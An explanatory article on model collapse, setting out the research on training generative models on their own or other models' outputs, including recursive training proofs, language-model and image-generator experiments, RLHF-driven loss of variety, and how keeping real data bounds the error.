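# Model collapse and the claim that training on model outputs cannot take AI beyond human data

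## What it means to train a model on model outputs

A generative model is a program that produces text, images or other material resembling the examples in its training data. People wrote most of the examples used to train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers now also train on text generated by models, sometimes on purpose and sometimes because the web pages they collect contain it. This text is a form of synthetic data, which is training data produced by a model or another automated procedure rather than written or recorded by people. Its use raises the question of whether a model that learns from human text and then from its own text can become better than the human text alone would allow.

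One view, the ceiling claim, is that training on model outputs cannot raise a system above what its human data support. On this view, the outputs derive from those data, so training on them can at best preserve what the data contained and will usually lose some of it.

Much of the claim's appeal comes from model collapse, in which successive models degrade when each trains on data generated by the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., *Nature*, 2024) reported this effect. How far the result supports the claim depends on what "training on model outputs" means, because the phrase covers several practices that differ in how much information the model gets from other sources.

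### Distributions, samples and tails

Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, give the standard formal picture. The training examples come from an unknown probability distribution, $p_{data}$. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, until the model's own distribution $p_θ$ comes close to it. A language model does this one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. It assigns a probability to every possible next token given the text so far, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

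$$p_θ(x) = \prod_{t} p_θ(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

To generate text, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it and repeats. This is sampling.

The tails of a distribution are its low-probability items. In text, they include unusual words, obscure names and uncommon ways of solving a problem. Together they can make up a good deal of what people write, but they are the items a finite sample is most likely to miss. Suppose a word has a probability of one in 10,000 at some point in a sentence, and someone draws 10,000 continuations. The chance that the word never appears is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent. A new model trained only on a sample without the word may still give it some probability by generalising from similar words, but the sample contains no direct evidence for it.

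Developers' sampling settings can thin the tails further. Temperature is a number that sharpens or flattens the distribution before each draw. If two possible tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, a temperature of 0.5 squares both numbers and rescales them, which reduces the less likely token to about 1.2 per cent. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a chosen total. With that total at 90 per cent, the less likely token is removed. These settings often make a single answer more reliable, but as Xie and Hu point out, they also prune rare events from any text later used as training data.

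### Loss and perplexity

Training adjusts a model to improve a score. For language models, the score is usually the loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the tokens in a text, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, is easier to interpret. Lower values of both are better. If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to four successive tokens, their negative base-2 logarithms are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The average is 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. When Shumailov and colleagues further trained a small language model from Meta on a collection of Wikipedia articles, its mean perplexity on that material fell from 115 to 34.

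A model's average loss can stay nearly the same while its predictions of rare data get much worse. Suppose one token in a thousand is of some rare kind, and the probability the model assigns to each of them drops to a tenth of its former value. The average loss rises by only 0.0023, which would move a perplexity of 20 to about 20.05. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates the expected loss over all real data from the expected loss on rare data alone.

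Perplexity also cannot show that a model has become better than its human data. It measures how well the model predicts human text, and no model can have a lower expected loss on that text than the distribution that produced it. Showing that a model has surpassed its data requires another measure, such as the share of mathematics problems it solves or the share of its programs that run correctly. A model could in principle do better on these measures than the average author of its training text, because the average author also makes mistakes.

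Developers train language models in stages. Pre-training starts from random parameters and uses a large and varied body of text. Fine-tuning continues training the model on a smaller set of examples, often questions paired with good answers. The main pre-training run for the base version of Olmo 3, a family of language models with open weights and training data, used 6 trillion tokens (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026, *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*). One of its fine-tuned versions then learned from about 2.3 million worked examples. Developers can use synthetic data at both stages, but results from one do not necessarily apply to the other, because a fine-tuned model starts with most of what it learned in pre-training, while a model in pre-training has only its training data.

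### Four practices that count as training on AI data

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (Li, Sun and Deng, 2026) sorts uses of synthetic data by whether an external signal reaches the training process. An external signal is information from outside the model's current outputs: fresh human data, a test result or a judge that stays fixed while the model changes. Training is a closed loop when nothing enters after the start except the model's own outputs and random numbers. This distinction is more useful than the fraction of the data that a machine wrote, because two training sets can both consist entirely of model outputs and still differ in the information used to select them.

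In **indiscriminate recursive training**, a developer fits a model to some data, samples a new dataset from that model, fits the next model to the new dataset, and repeats the process without ever checking the outputs. In the pure form, no outside information enters after the first round.

The familiar approximation to training on model outputs is training on a web crawl that includes AI-written pages. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for errors by AI-text detectors. It estimates that about 24 per cent of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, against almost none before 2022. The share had been growing by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year over the previous two years.

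That is a large and fast change, but a crawl is still some way from a closed loop. The estimate counts only about one page in four, including pages where someone used a model to tidy up their own prose. The growth is also uneven. The share was 11.6 per cent among the most heavily linked domains and 27.5 per cent among the least linked, so a developer who favoured well-linked sites would collect fewer of these pages.

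**Mixing outputs with human data.** A clinic might have 500 records of a rare illness and have a model write 4,500 more, so as to train a diagnostic system on the whole set. Xie and Hu write the mixture at round *t* as

$$D_t = (1 - λ_t)\,D_0 + λ_t\,p_{θ_t}$$

where $D_0$ is the distribution of the human data, $p_{θ_t}$ is that of the current model, and λ is the synthetic share, 0.9 in the clinic's case. The outside information is in the 500 real records. It makes a difference whether the clinic reuses the same 500 at every round or collects new ones. The old records keep pulling the model back towards the original distribution, but they add no new cases to it. New records can.

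**Filtered self-training.** The model generates many outputs, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and training uses only those it accepted. A verifier may be a proof checker, a suite of software tests or a trained judge. For an everyday example, take a programming exercise that a model solves on one attempt in twenty. Out of 200 attempts about ten pass the tests, and the developer trains on those ten. The model wrote every line of the new training data. Even so, the data do not follow the model's distribution, in which 95 per cent of attempts fail. Li and colleagues express this as

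$$π^{acc}(y \mid x) \propto π(y \mid x)\,a(x, y)$$

where π is the model's distribution over answers *y* to a prompt *x*, and *a* is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 if it does not. What enters from outside is the verdict, at most one bit for each attempt, along with whatever knowledge went into writing the exercise and its tests. A verdict is only as good as the test behind it, and a program that passes may still contain a bug that nobody tested for.

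In **distillation**, one model, the student, trains on the outputs of another, the teacher. A company that wants a model small enough to run on a phone can have a much larger one answer a few million questions and train the small one to imitate the answers. The 2.3 million worked examples for Olmo 3 were produced this way. Karouzos and colleagues list two teachers, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, for a student with 7 billion parameters. The outside information is whatever the teachers had absorbed that the student's own training data lacked, which can be a great deal. A student's gains from distillation do not show that any model has surpassed the teachers, so the claim that human data sets a ceiling needs to specify whether it means the student's human data or the teachers'.

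Developers often combine these practices. After learning from its two teachers, the same Olmo 3 model was trained with reinforcement learning, in which a reward strengthens some outputs over others. Automatic checks supplied the reward. Calling such a model "trained on AI data" is accurate but leaves out most of the information needed to predict whether it improves.

### Model collapse, mode collapse and lost variety

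Three different phenomena make a model's outputs less varied, and writers sometimes confuse them. Model collapse, as Shumailov and colleagues define it, occurs across generations of models and requires that one model's outputs become the next one's training data. Early on, the models lose information about the tails of the original distribution. Later they converge on a distribution that bears little resemblance to the original, often with much less variance.

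Mode collapse is an older term, from research on generative adversarial networks. These image models consist of a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. If the discriminator learns too slowly, the generator can reduce its loss by producing only a few kinds of image that reliably pass as real. A generator trained on images of ten kinds of animal might end up producing only convincing cats and dogs. The name refers to the modes, or peaks, of the data distribution, most of which are missing from the generator's output. This can happen in a single training run, with real photographs available to the discriminator throughout. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in 28 papers on the subject, and one of them, the loss or blurring of modes of the real data, is sometimes called mode collapse.

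Preference training narrows outputs by another route. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model then trains towards answers with a high predicted reward, subject to a penalty for straying from its starting point. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, set out the distribution that best satisfies this objective:

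$$π^*(y \mid x) = \frac{π_{base}(y \mid x)\,\exp(β\,r(x,y))}{\sum_{y'} π_{base}(y' \mid x)\,\exp(β\,r(x,y'))}$$

Here $π_{base}$ is the model before preference training, *r* is the reward, and β grows as the penalty weakens. If two answers are equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better-rewarded answer ends up with a probability of 73 per cent when β is 10 and 99.3 per cent when β is 50. When the penalty is weak, then, the model almost always gives the better-rewarded answer, even if the gap in reward is small, as it might be when only a slight majority of the people who compared the answers preferred it.

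In ordinary use, RLHF also feeds a model its own outputs, because the training program samples answers and scores them, but this sampling does not cause the narrowing. Dierking and colleagues ran RLHF on multiple-choice questions, where they could compute the expected reward exactly over the listed options without sampling. Their models still converged on the favoured side of each question. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the penalty only opposes.

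The effect is well documented in language models. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) examined the process stage by stage. According to Karouzos and colleagues, the study found that RLHF reduces variety both among answers to one prompt and across answers to different prompts.

Preference training does not always cause most of the loss of variety. Karouzos and colleagues followed several versions of Olmo 3 and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. In one version, fine-tuning on the outputs of two teacher models removed 62 per cent of the base model's variety, and the preference stage removed only another 4 per cent. In a version with more varied fine-tuning data, the losses were 38 and 23 per cent. That second version started from the first one's fine-tuned model,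 so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data. Versions that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with automatic checks kept 93 per cent of the variety. The 62 per cent loss came from training on model outputs, but in a single round with two fixed teachers, not over successive generations of models. Some of the lost variety also consisted of wrong answers. On a test of short programming tasks, only 38 per cent of the narrowing remained when the researchers compared only correct answers.

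Loose terminology makes it easy to cite one of these effects as evidence for another. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, for instance, uses "model collapse" for what happens when developers fine-tune a chatbot, and mentions ChatGPT's small stock of jokes. This is a real loss of variety, but it isn't evidence of what happens when models train on one another's text over many generations.

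Some cases involve both mechanisms. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) examines why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1. The company's researchers traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality, which scored answers with these creatures higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked. This was narrowing by reward, but some of the model's answers then went into later fine-tuning data, and a search of the data for GPT-5.5 found many examples containing goblins. OpenAI describes the result as a feedback loop but does not estimate how much of the increase came from the reward and how much from reusing the outputs.

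## What the collapse experiments and proofs showed

Two groups reported within weeks of each other in 2023 that generative models degrade when each is trained on the output of the one before. *The Curse of Recursion* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2023) combined proofs about very simple models with an experiment on a small language model, and *Nature* published a revised version in July 2024. *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD* (Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2024), first posted in July 2023, dealt mainly with image generators. In both papers, the models lost variety, quality or both. How fast models degrade, and whether they stop degrading, depends on how many samples each generation produces, how it generates them and what other data the next model trains on.

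### Where the errors come from

Shumailov and colleagues trace collapse to three kinds of error. Statistical approximation error arises because a training set is finite, so some items appear too often, too rarely or not at all. It disappears as the number of samples goes to infinity. Functional expressivity error arises when a model cannot represent the distribution it is learning, as when a single bell curve is fitted to data with two peaks. Functional approximation error comes from the training procedure, which may favour some solutions over others even with unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. The 2023 preprint had only one category for model errors.

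They call the statistical error primary because it returns at every generation. The single bell curve describes the two humps badly from the start, but if the next modeller could draw infinitely many points from that curve, the fit would recover it exactly and add no further error. With a finite sample, each generation adds a new error to those it inherits.

The formal set-up specifies what goes into each new dataset. A modeller fits a distribution $p_{θ_{i+1}}$ to the data of generation *i* and then draws the next dataset from

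$$p_{i+1} = α_i\,p_{θ_{i+1}} + β_i\,p_i + γ_i\,p_0$$

Here α is the share of each new dataset that comes from the newly fitted model, β the share from the distribution behind the current dataset, and γ the share from the original human distribution. The proofs assume that β and γ are zero, so each new dataset consists entirely of the newest model's output. Researchers call this replacement.

Like the preprint, the *Nature* article originally gave the assumption as α = γ = 0. Taken literally, this means that every dataset is drawn from the same unchanging distribution and contains no model output. *Author Correction* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2025) changed the line to β = γ = 0. The theorems stand because the derivations already used only the newest model's output. However, they apply only when new model output replaces the old data, and the results change when developers keep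 that data.

### Drawing from a finite list

In the simplest case, which has no modelling error, the "model" is a table of how often each item on a finite list, such as the words in a vocabulary, appeared in the last sample. The next generation draws *M* items according to that table and counts them to make a new table. An item missing from one sample gets a count of zero and can never return.

This process is a Markov chain, so the next table depends only on the current one. Its absorbing states, which it cannot leave once it enters them, are the tables in which all *M* draws produced the same item. Every generation has a nonzero chance of producing such a table, so the chain ends in one with probability 1.

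An item's chance of becoming the sole survivor equals its original probability, because its expected share stays the same from one generation to the next and its final share is either 0 or 1. A word with an original probability of 1/1,000 therefore has a 0.1 per cent chance of becoming the only word left and a 99.9 per cent chance of disappearing.

Rare items usually go first. Like the rare word in the earlier example, an item with a probability of 1/1,000 has about a 37 per cent chance of being missing from a sample of 1,000. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, worked out how such losses build up. If a rare item appears *c* times in the original dataset, the chance that it has vanished by generation *k* is close to

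$$e^{-c\,g_k}, \qquad g_1 = 1, \qquad g_{k+1} = 1 - e^{-g_k}$$

and $g_k$ always lies between 1/*k* and 3/*k*. The formula gives these chances of loss:

| Appearances in the original data | Lost by generation 1 | Lost by generation 10 | Lost by generation 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% | 98% |
| 10 | under 0.01% | 18% | 82% |
| 100 | practically 0 | under 0.01% | 14% |

An item thus survives for a time roughly proportional to how often it occurred at the start. Suresh and colleagues tested this with n-gram models, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. They trained the models on wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and produced a million tokens in each generation. Their bounds tracked the number of distinct tokens that survived, even for longer sequences than the theory covers.

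Collapse to a single item takes far longer. Schaeffer and colleagues put the expected number of generations at roughly the sample size *M* times the entropy of the original distribution, a measure of how spread out it is. That estimate is too high when the list is long. Each item in a sample is a copy of an item in the previous sample, and a standard result from population genetics places the common ancestor of a whole sample about 2*M* generations back. Either way, a training set of a trillion tokens would need something like a trillion generations to collapse to a single item. That outcome doesn't matter in practice for such a system, but items that occur once or twice begin to disappear in the first generation.

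In a neural network, unlike in a frequency table, a word missing from one sample can keep some probability and reappear in the next. Shumailov and colleagues extend the absorbing-state argument to computer models in general, reasoning that computers store parameters with limited precision, so a given model can take only finitely many forms. The extension requires that the model be able to put all its probability on one output, and they do not estimate how long that would take.

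### Refitting a bell curve

For continuous data, Shumailov and colleagues prove a theorem about Gaussian distributions, the bell curves that a mean and a variance define. Start with any data that vary at all. Estimate their mean and variance, draw a fixed number of new points from the Gaussian with those values, and repeat. As the generation number *k* grows,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[W_2^2\big(N(μ_k, Σ_k),\, D_0\big)\right] \to \infty \qquad \text{and} \qquad Σ_k \to 0 \ \text{ with probability 1}$$

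where $Σ_k$ is the variance, or with several dimensions the matrix of variances and covariances, and $D_0$ is the original distribution. $W_2$, the Wasserstein-2 distance, measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. The spread of the data thus shrinks to nothing, while the expected squared distance from the original grows without limit.

It may seem odd that the variance shrinks, because the formula for estimating it is unbiased: averaged over many samples, it gives the right answer. In one dimension, Suresh and colleagues write the change over one generation as

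$$σ_{k+1}^2 = σ_k^2 \cdot \frac{χ^2_{M-1}}{M-1}$$

where *M* is the number of samples and the fraction is a random multiplier whose average is exactly 1. Repeated multiplication by numbers that average 1 usually leads downwards, however. A rise of 50 per cent followed by a fall of 50 per cent leaves 75 per cent of the starting amount. In this case the logarithm of the multiplier averages about −1/(*M* − 1), so after *k* generations a typical run has about $e^{-k/(M-1)}$ times its original variance.

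With 100 samples per generation, the variance typically halves in about 0.693 × 99, or 69, generations. With ten samples, halving takes about six generations, and with a million it takes almost 700,000. The average variance over all runs never changes, because the few runs in which the variance grows balance the many in which it shrinks.

Suresh and colleagues also prove a bound on the stragglers. The chance that the standard deviation is still above a level ε at generation *k* is at most

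$$\frac{σ_0}{ε}\,e^{-k/(4M-1)}$$

With 100 samples, the standard deviation in a typical run takes about 455 generations to fall to a tenth of its original value. The bound guarantees that at least 95 per cent of runs reach that point by about generation 2,100. Both generation counts grow in proportion to the number of samples, and Suresh and colleagues conclude that collapse in these simple distributions is slow when there are many samples.

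The theorem also requires the sample size to stay fixed. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) considers estimating a Gaussian's mean. With *n* samples at every generation, the expected squared error grows without limit. If the sample size doubles each generation and the data have a variance of 1, the error never exceeds 2/*n*, because each generation adds half as much error as the one before. Doubling soon requires very large samples, but the result qualifies the suggestion in *A Note on Shumailov et al. (2024)* (2024) that collapse is a statistical phenomenon and may be unavoidable.

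### Fine-tuning a small language model

Shumailov and colleagues tested two simple kinds of generative model before turning to language. The first, a Gaussian mixture, describes data as a sum of several bell curves. The second, a variational autoencoder, is a neural network that compresses images into a few numbers and decodes new numbers into new images. The researchers trained both from scratch at each generation, using only the previous generation's output. DeepLearning.AI's summary of the work, *study reveals serious defects in models trained on their own content*, reports that the mixture had shrunk to a tiny region by generation 2,000, and that by generation 20 the autoencoder's handwritten digits looked like a blend of all ten.

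The language experiment began with OPT-125m, the small, 125-million-parameter Meta model from the earlier perplexity example. The researchers fine-tuned it on wikitext2, cut into blocks of 64 tokens. They then had the fine-tuned model continue each block for another 64 tokens, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They fine-tuned the next model on that dataset. They repeated this for nine generations after the first and ran the experiment five times with different random seeds.

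The model wrote its continuations by five-way beam search, which keeps only the five most probable partial continuations at each step. This favours probable text and removes part of the tails at every generation, however large the dataset. The proofs assume unbiased random draws, so the experiment doesn't isolate the sampling error they describe. The researchers also appear to have taken the 64-token prompts from the original articles at every generation. If so, human text still influenced the outputs even when later models no longer trained on it.

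The researchers compared two conditions. In one, training lasted five epochs, or passes through the data, and the later models saw no original text. In the other, it lasted ten epochs, and each new generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data. Without original text, performance on real articles got worse, but not drastically. The *Nature* article describes the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which is hard to reconcile with the first model's perplexity of 34. Schaeffer and colleagues used the plot in the preprint to find that perplexity rose, fell back partway and settled 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's level. Starting from 34, that would be about 38 to 51, still far better than the 115 that OPT-125m scored before any fine-tuning.

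Shumailov and colleagues report only minor degradation when 10 per cent of the original text was kept in the training data. The conditions with and without original text also differed in the number of epochs, so the real data may not account for all of the difference.

The researchers also used the first model to score the text that later models produced. A growing share of it consisted of sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, which is consistent with a loss of tails. But the text also contained a growing number of sequences that the first model would almost never have generated.

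Their best-known example uses a passage about the building of English church towers before 1360 as the prompt. The first model's continuation is about Revival architecture and soon contradicts itself, dating an 18th-century church to the late 19th century. The next model's mentions a St. Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. By generation 5 the continuation is a list of languages, and in generation 9 it is a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. The example follows a single prompt, and the perplexity figures suggest that the average decline was milder.

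Text generators often repeat themselves, so the researchers checked whether repetition might explain the results. They reran the experiment with a repetition penalty of 2.0, which makes the model less likely to reuse what it has already written. Later models did worse, and perplexity doubled compared with the original run, because the penalty had pushed the model into less suitable continuations and the next model learned from those. Repetition alone therefore does not account for the decline, although the test does not show how much of it came from beam search.

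This proof of concept shows that errors in one neural network's text can pass to the next network and accumulate within a few generations, at least when the text comes from beam search and nobody filters it. It does not measure how quickly frontier models, the largest and most capable systems, would decline if such text were used in pre-training. Every model in the series began with what OPT-125m had already learned from human text, whereas a model in pre-training starts without that knowledge. Shumailov and colleagues argue that this makes their test conservative, because fine-tuning should change a model only moderately. They add that larger experiments without fine-tuning would be easy to do, but they chose not to run them because of the energy required.

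Other features of the experiment may exaggerate the effect. Developers of frontier models use far more data, filter it and do not have a small model generate all of it. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta's pre-training data grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more. The 2023 preprint reported "only early signs of model collapse" in fine-tuned language models. The *Nature* version calls collapse universal across families of models, but acknowledges that the theory describes the limit of infinitely many generations, while the experiments covered only a few.

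### Image generators in three training loops

Alemohammad and colleagues trained their models from scratch at each generation and compared three training loops. In the fully synthetic loop, every model after the first trains only on images from earlier models. In the synthetic augmentation loop, each model also trains on the same real images. In the fresh data loop, each model trains on new real images along with the synthetic ones.

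The main experiments used StyleGAN2, a generative adversarial network, on 70,000 photographs of faces, and a diffusion model on 60,000 handwritten digits. A diffusion model generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. The researchers compared the outputs with real images using the Fréchet inception distance (FID). An image-recognition network converts each image into a list of features, and the FID is the Wasserstein-2 distance between Gaussians fitted to the real and generated features. Lower values are better. They also measured quality by precision, the share of generated images that closely resemble real ones, and variety by recall, the share of real images that the generated set covers.

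The researchers also varied how the models generated their images. Users of image generators often prefer settings that give cleaner but more similar pictures, as a low temperature does for text. They describe this sampling bias with a number λ between 0 and 1, where 1 means no bias and smaller values keep the outputs closer to the most typical images.

In the fully synthetic loop without bias, FID rose and both precision and recall fell over the generations. A faint cross-hatched pattern in the first generation's faces became steadily more visible, and by the tenth generation the digits were illegible. With bias, the images stayed realistic, but variety disappeared faster. The digit model at λ = 0.8 eventually produced more or less one version of each digit. FID rose here too, because a set of nearly identical good images is still far from the real distribution.

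The slow rates of collapse that Suresh and colleagues calculated assume unbiased sampling, so they are less reassuring when sampling favors typical outputs. In the Gaussian version of the loop, Alemohammad and colleagues multiply the variance by a factor λ before each draw. If λ is 0.9, the variance halves in about seven generations, even with unlimited samples. Collecting more data can slow the collapse caused by sampling error, but not the narrowing caused by a preference for typical outputs.

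**Fixed real data.** In the face experiment with the augmentation loop, Alemohammad and colleagues kept all 70,000 photographs and added 70,000 new synthetic images to the pool at each generation. The same symptoms appeared, but more slowly, and they concluded that fixed real data delay the decline but cannot prevent it. Their Gaussian simulations in 100 dimensions support part of this. With more than 100 real points, adding synthetic points always made the final model worse than one trained on the real points alone. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* (2024) has since reported a training method that prevents the decline entirely in this loop, so the earlier result may depend on the usual way of training on the added images.

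In the fresh data loop, by contrast, where each generation trains on new real data as well as synthetic data, model quality settles at a level that depends on the amounts of real and synthetic data and on the sampling bias, but not on the initial model. In one test on digits, each generation received 2,000 new real images and 2,000 synthetic ones. Runs that began with 2,000 and 3,000 real images converged to the same FID.

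Synthetic data can help here. Real images from earlier generations have influenced the synthetic ones, so a new model that trains on both real and synthetic images learns indirectly from more real images than it sees. Alemohammad and colleagues measure the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of real points that would produce an equally good model without any synthetic data. In their Gaussian simulations without bias, adding synthetic data always raised this number. With bias, adding synthetic data helped only up to a threshold, beyond which the model would have done better on its fresh real data alone. This threshold, measured as the ratio of synthetic to real data, fell as the amount of real data grew.

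Another simulation kept the share of real data constant while the whole dataset grew. Without bias, the models kept improving, though more slowly than they would have on real data. Improvement eventually almost stopped with even slight bias. This differs from collapse because the models need not get worse from one generation to the next, but it could matter just as much to a company that expects more data to bring better models.

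### Why experts read the same results differently

Alemohammad and colleagues call a series of models "MAD", for Model Autophagy Disorder, if its expected distance from the real distribution grows with each generation. That differs from Shumailov and colleagues' definition, which begins with the loss of tails, and other papers use still other tests. The eight definitions that Schaeffer and colleagues collected fall into three families:

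| What the definition concerns | What counts as collapse |
|---|---|
| Average loss on real data | A catastrophic increase; any increase at all; growth without limit over the generations |
| Shape of the model's distribution | Variance shrinks towards zero; modes disappear or blur together; rare real items disappear; outputs appear that the real distribution would not produce |
| Value of additional data | More data no longer improve the model at the rate expected from real data |

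Whether the StyleGAN2 face experiment showed collapse depends on the definition. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the FID in the augmentation loop doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse, which it is if any increase in FID counts. In 2024, a group led by Matthias Gerstgrasser agreed on the shape of the curve but concluded that the growing pool of data had avoided collapse, because they reserved the term for an error that grows without limit. *Self-Improving Diffusion Models with Synthetic Data* calls this pattern "mitigated MADness", meaning that models stop getting worse but remain worse than the first generation.

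For someone deciding whether to train on such images, the level at which FID plateaus is more useful to know than whether the result is called collapse. A doubled FID may be unacceptable in a medical image generator but unimportant in a tool for making cartoon avatars.

The Gaussian theorem combines two effects that readers can easily mistake for one. In one dimension, the squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two Gaussians is

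$$W_2^2 = (μ_k - μ_0)^2 + (σ_k - σ_0)^2$$

As the standard deviation $σ_k$ shrinks to zero, the second term approaches the original variance, $σ_0^2$. Schaeffer and colleagues mistakenly give its limit as zero, but their main point holds because a term that approaches a fixed value cannot make the distance grow without limit. The distance grows because the mean takes a random step at every generation. Averaged over all runs, the mean's squared distance from its starting point increases by $σ_0^2/M$ each time. With 100 samples per generation, that average equals the original variance after 100 generations and 100 times the original variance after 10,000.

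Yet Suresh and colleagues show that the mean of every run settles at some finite value. The size of each step depends on the current variance, so the steps shrink as the variance does. The average across runs keeps growing because the variance becomes very large in a dwindling minority of them. A typical series of models ends at a narrow peak somewhere near the original data, having lost almost all of the data's variety.

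Whether the language-model experiment shows collapse also depends on the definition. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that its perplexity plateau is not collapse in the sense of unlimited error, lost modes or lost tails. They say it qualifies only because the later models produced sequences foreign to the original distribution. They are right about unlimited error. Their claim about tails is less secure, because average perplexity can hide a large loss on rare items, and the later outputs did shift towards text to which the first model assigned high probability. Settling the question would require measuring the later models' loss on rare real text separately, which Shumailov and colleagues do not report.

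## What changes when real data are kept

The collapse proofs assume replacement, in which each model trains only on the previous model's output. Few developers would throw away their original data, however, and old web pages usually stay in the archives. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original data plus the output of every earlier model. *Model Collapse Demystified* (Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, 2024) proved that error grows without limit under replacement in a simple regression model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) extended the argument to prove that under accumulation the error never exceeds about 1.65 times its starting value.

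### Fitting a line to its own predictions

Suppose a modeller wants to predict house prices from *d* features, such as floor area and age. The true price is

$$y = x \cdot w^* + ε$$

where *x* lists a house's features, $w^*$ holds the true weights and ε is random noise with variance σ². The modeller has *T* houses and estimates the weights by least squares, which minimises the squared prediction errors. If the features are independent and on a common scale, the first model's expected test error is

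$$\frac{σ^2 d}{T - d - 1}$$

With 10 features, 111 houses and a noise variance of 1, that is 0.1.

The next dataset contains the same houses, but with prices that the first model predicts plus fresh noise. Under replacement, the second modeller sees only these new prices. Least squares then returns the first model's weights plus a new error, $e_2$, of the same typical size as the first:

$$\hat{w}_n = \hat{w}_{n-1} + e_n$$

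The errors are independent, so their expected squares add up. After *n* generations the expected error is *n* times that of the first model.

Under accumulation, modeller *n* has *n* price lists for the same houses, and the least-squares fit to all of them is the average of the *n* separate fits. The first *n* − 1 fits average to $\hat{w}_{n-1}$, because that is how the previous modeller obtained it. The fit to the newest list is $\hat{w}_{n-1} + e_n$. The overall average is therefore

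$$\hat{w}_n = \frac{(n-1)\,\hat{w}_{n-1} + (\hat{w}_{n-1} + e_n)}{n} = \hat{w}_{n-1} + \frac{e_n}{n}$$

Each new error has a weight of only 1/*n*, so it adds 1/*n*² to the expected squared error. The total, as a multiple of the first model's error, is

$$1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{n^2} < \frac{π^2}{6} \approx 1.645$$

Accumulation also gives later modellers more data, which could explain the difference by itself. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore include an intermediate case, which Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe pointed out to them. Modeller *n* gets *n* times as much data as the first, all from the newest model. The error then grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, slowly but without limit.

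| Generation | Replacement | Replacement with growing datasets | Accumulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| Limit | none | none | 1.645 |

By the tenth generation, the error in the house-price example is 1.0 under replacement and 0.155 under accumulation.

No new real prices enter after the start, so by generation 100 only 1 per cent of the prices are real. The error still stays bounded, because the growing pool dilutes each new mistake. But the first model's error carries over in full to every later model, and no later model has a lower expected error than the first. The models generate only prices, so the houses stay real and the loop cannot lose rare types of house the way a text generator can lose rare words.

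### Stories, molecules and faces

Gerstgrasser and colleagues tested the idea on text by training small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the stories, so the experiment's "real" data were already synthetic. The results therefore show how far a series of models drifts from its starting dataset, which is not quite the same as drifting from human writing.

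Each generation produced as much new text as the original collection contained, and each new model started from random parameters. The table gives the loss on held-out stories (lower is better).

| Model and sampling temperature | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulation | Generation 4, replacement | Generation 10, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 design, 9 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
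| The same model, 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2 design, 126 million parameters, 1.0 | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not reported |

A loss of 1.82 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6, a loss of 2.91 to about 18, and a loss of 9.85 to about 19,000. The low temperature severely damaged the model under replacement but made almost no difference under accumulation, at least over four generations. In the intermediate case, where the synthetic datasets grew, the small GPT-2 model's loss reached 2.18 by generation 4, so the original stories mattered as well as the amount of text.

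Under accumulation, later models trained for more steps because their datasets were larger, so the synthetic data may not be what lowered the loss. A smaller run on a fifth of the stories helps separate the two effects. One pass over the original stories gave a loss of 2.56. By generation 4, one pass over the accumulated pool, which was four times as large, gave 2.28. Three passes over the original stories alone gave 1.99. In this comparison, training repeatedly on the originals lowered the loss more than adding three generations of synthetic stories, and it took fewer training steps.

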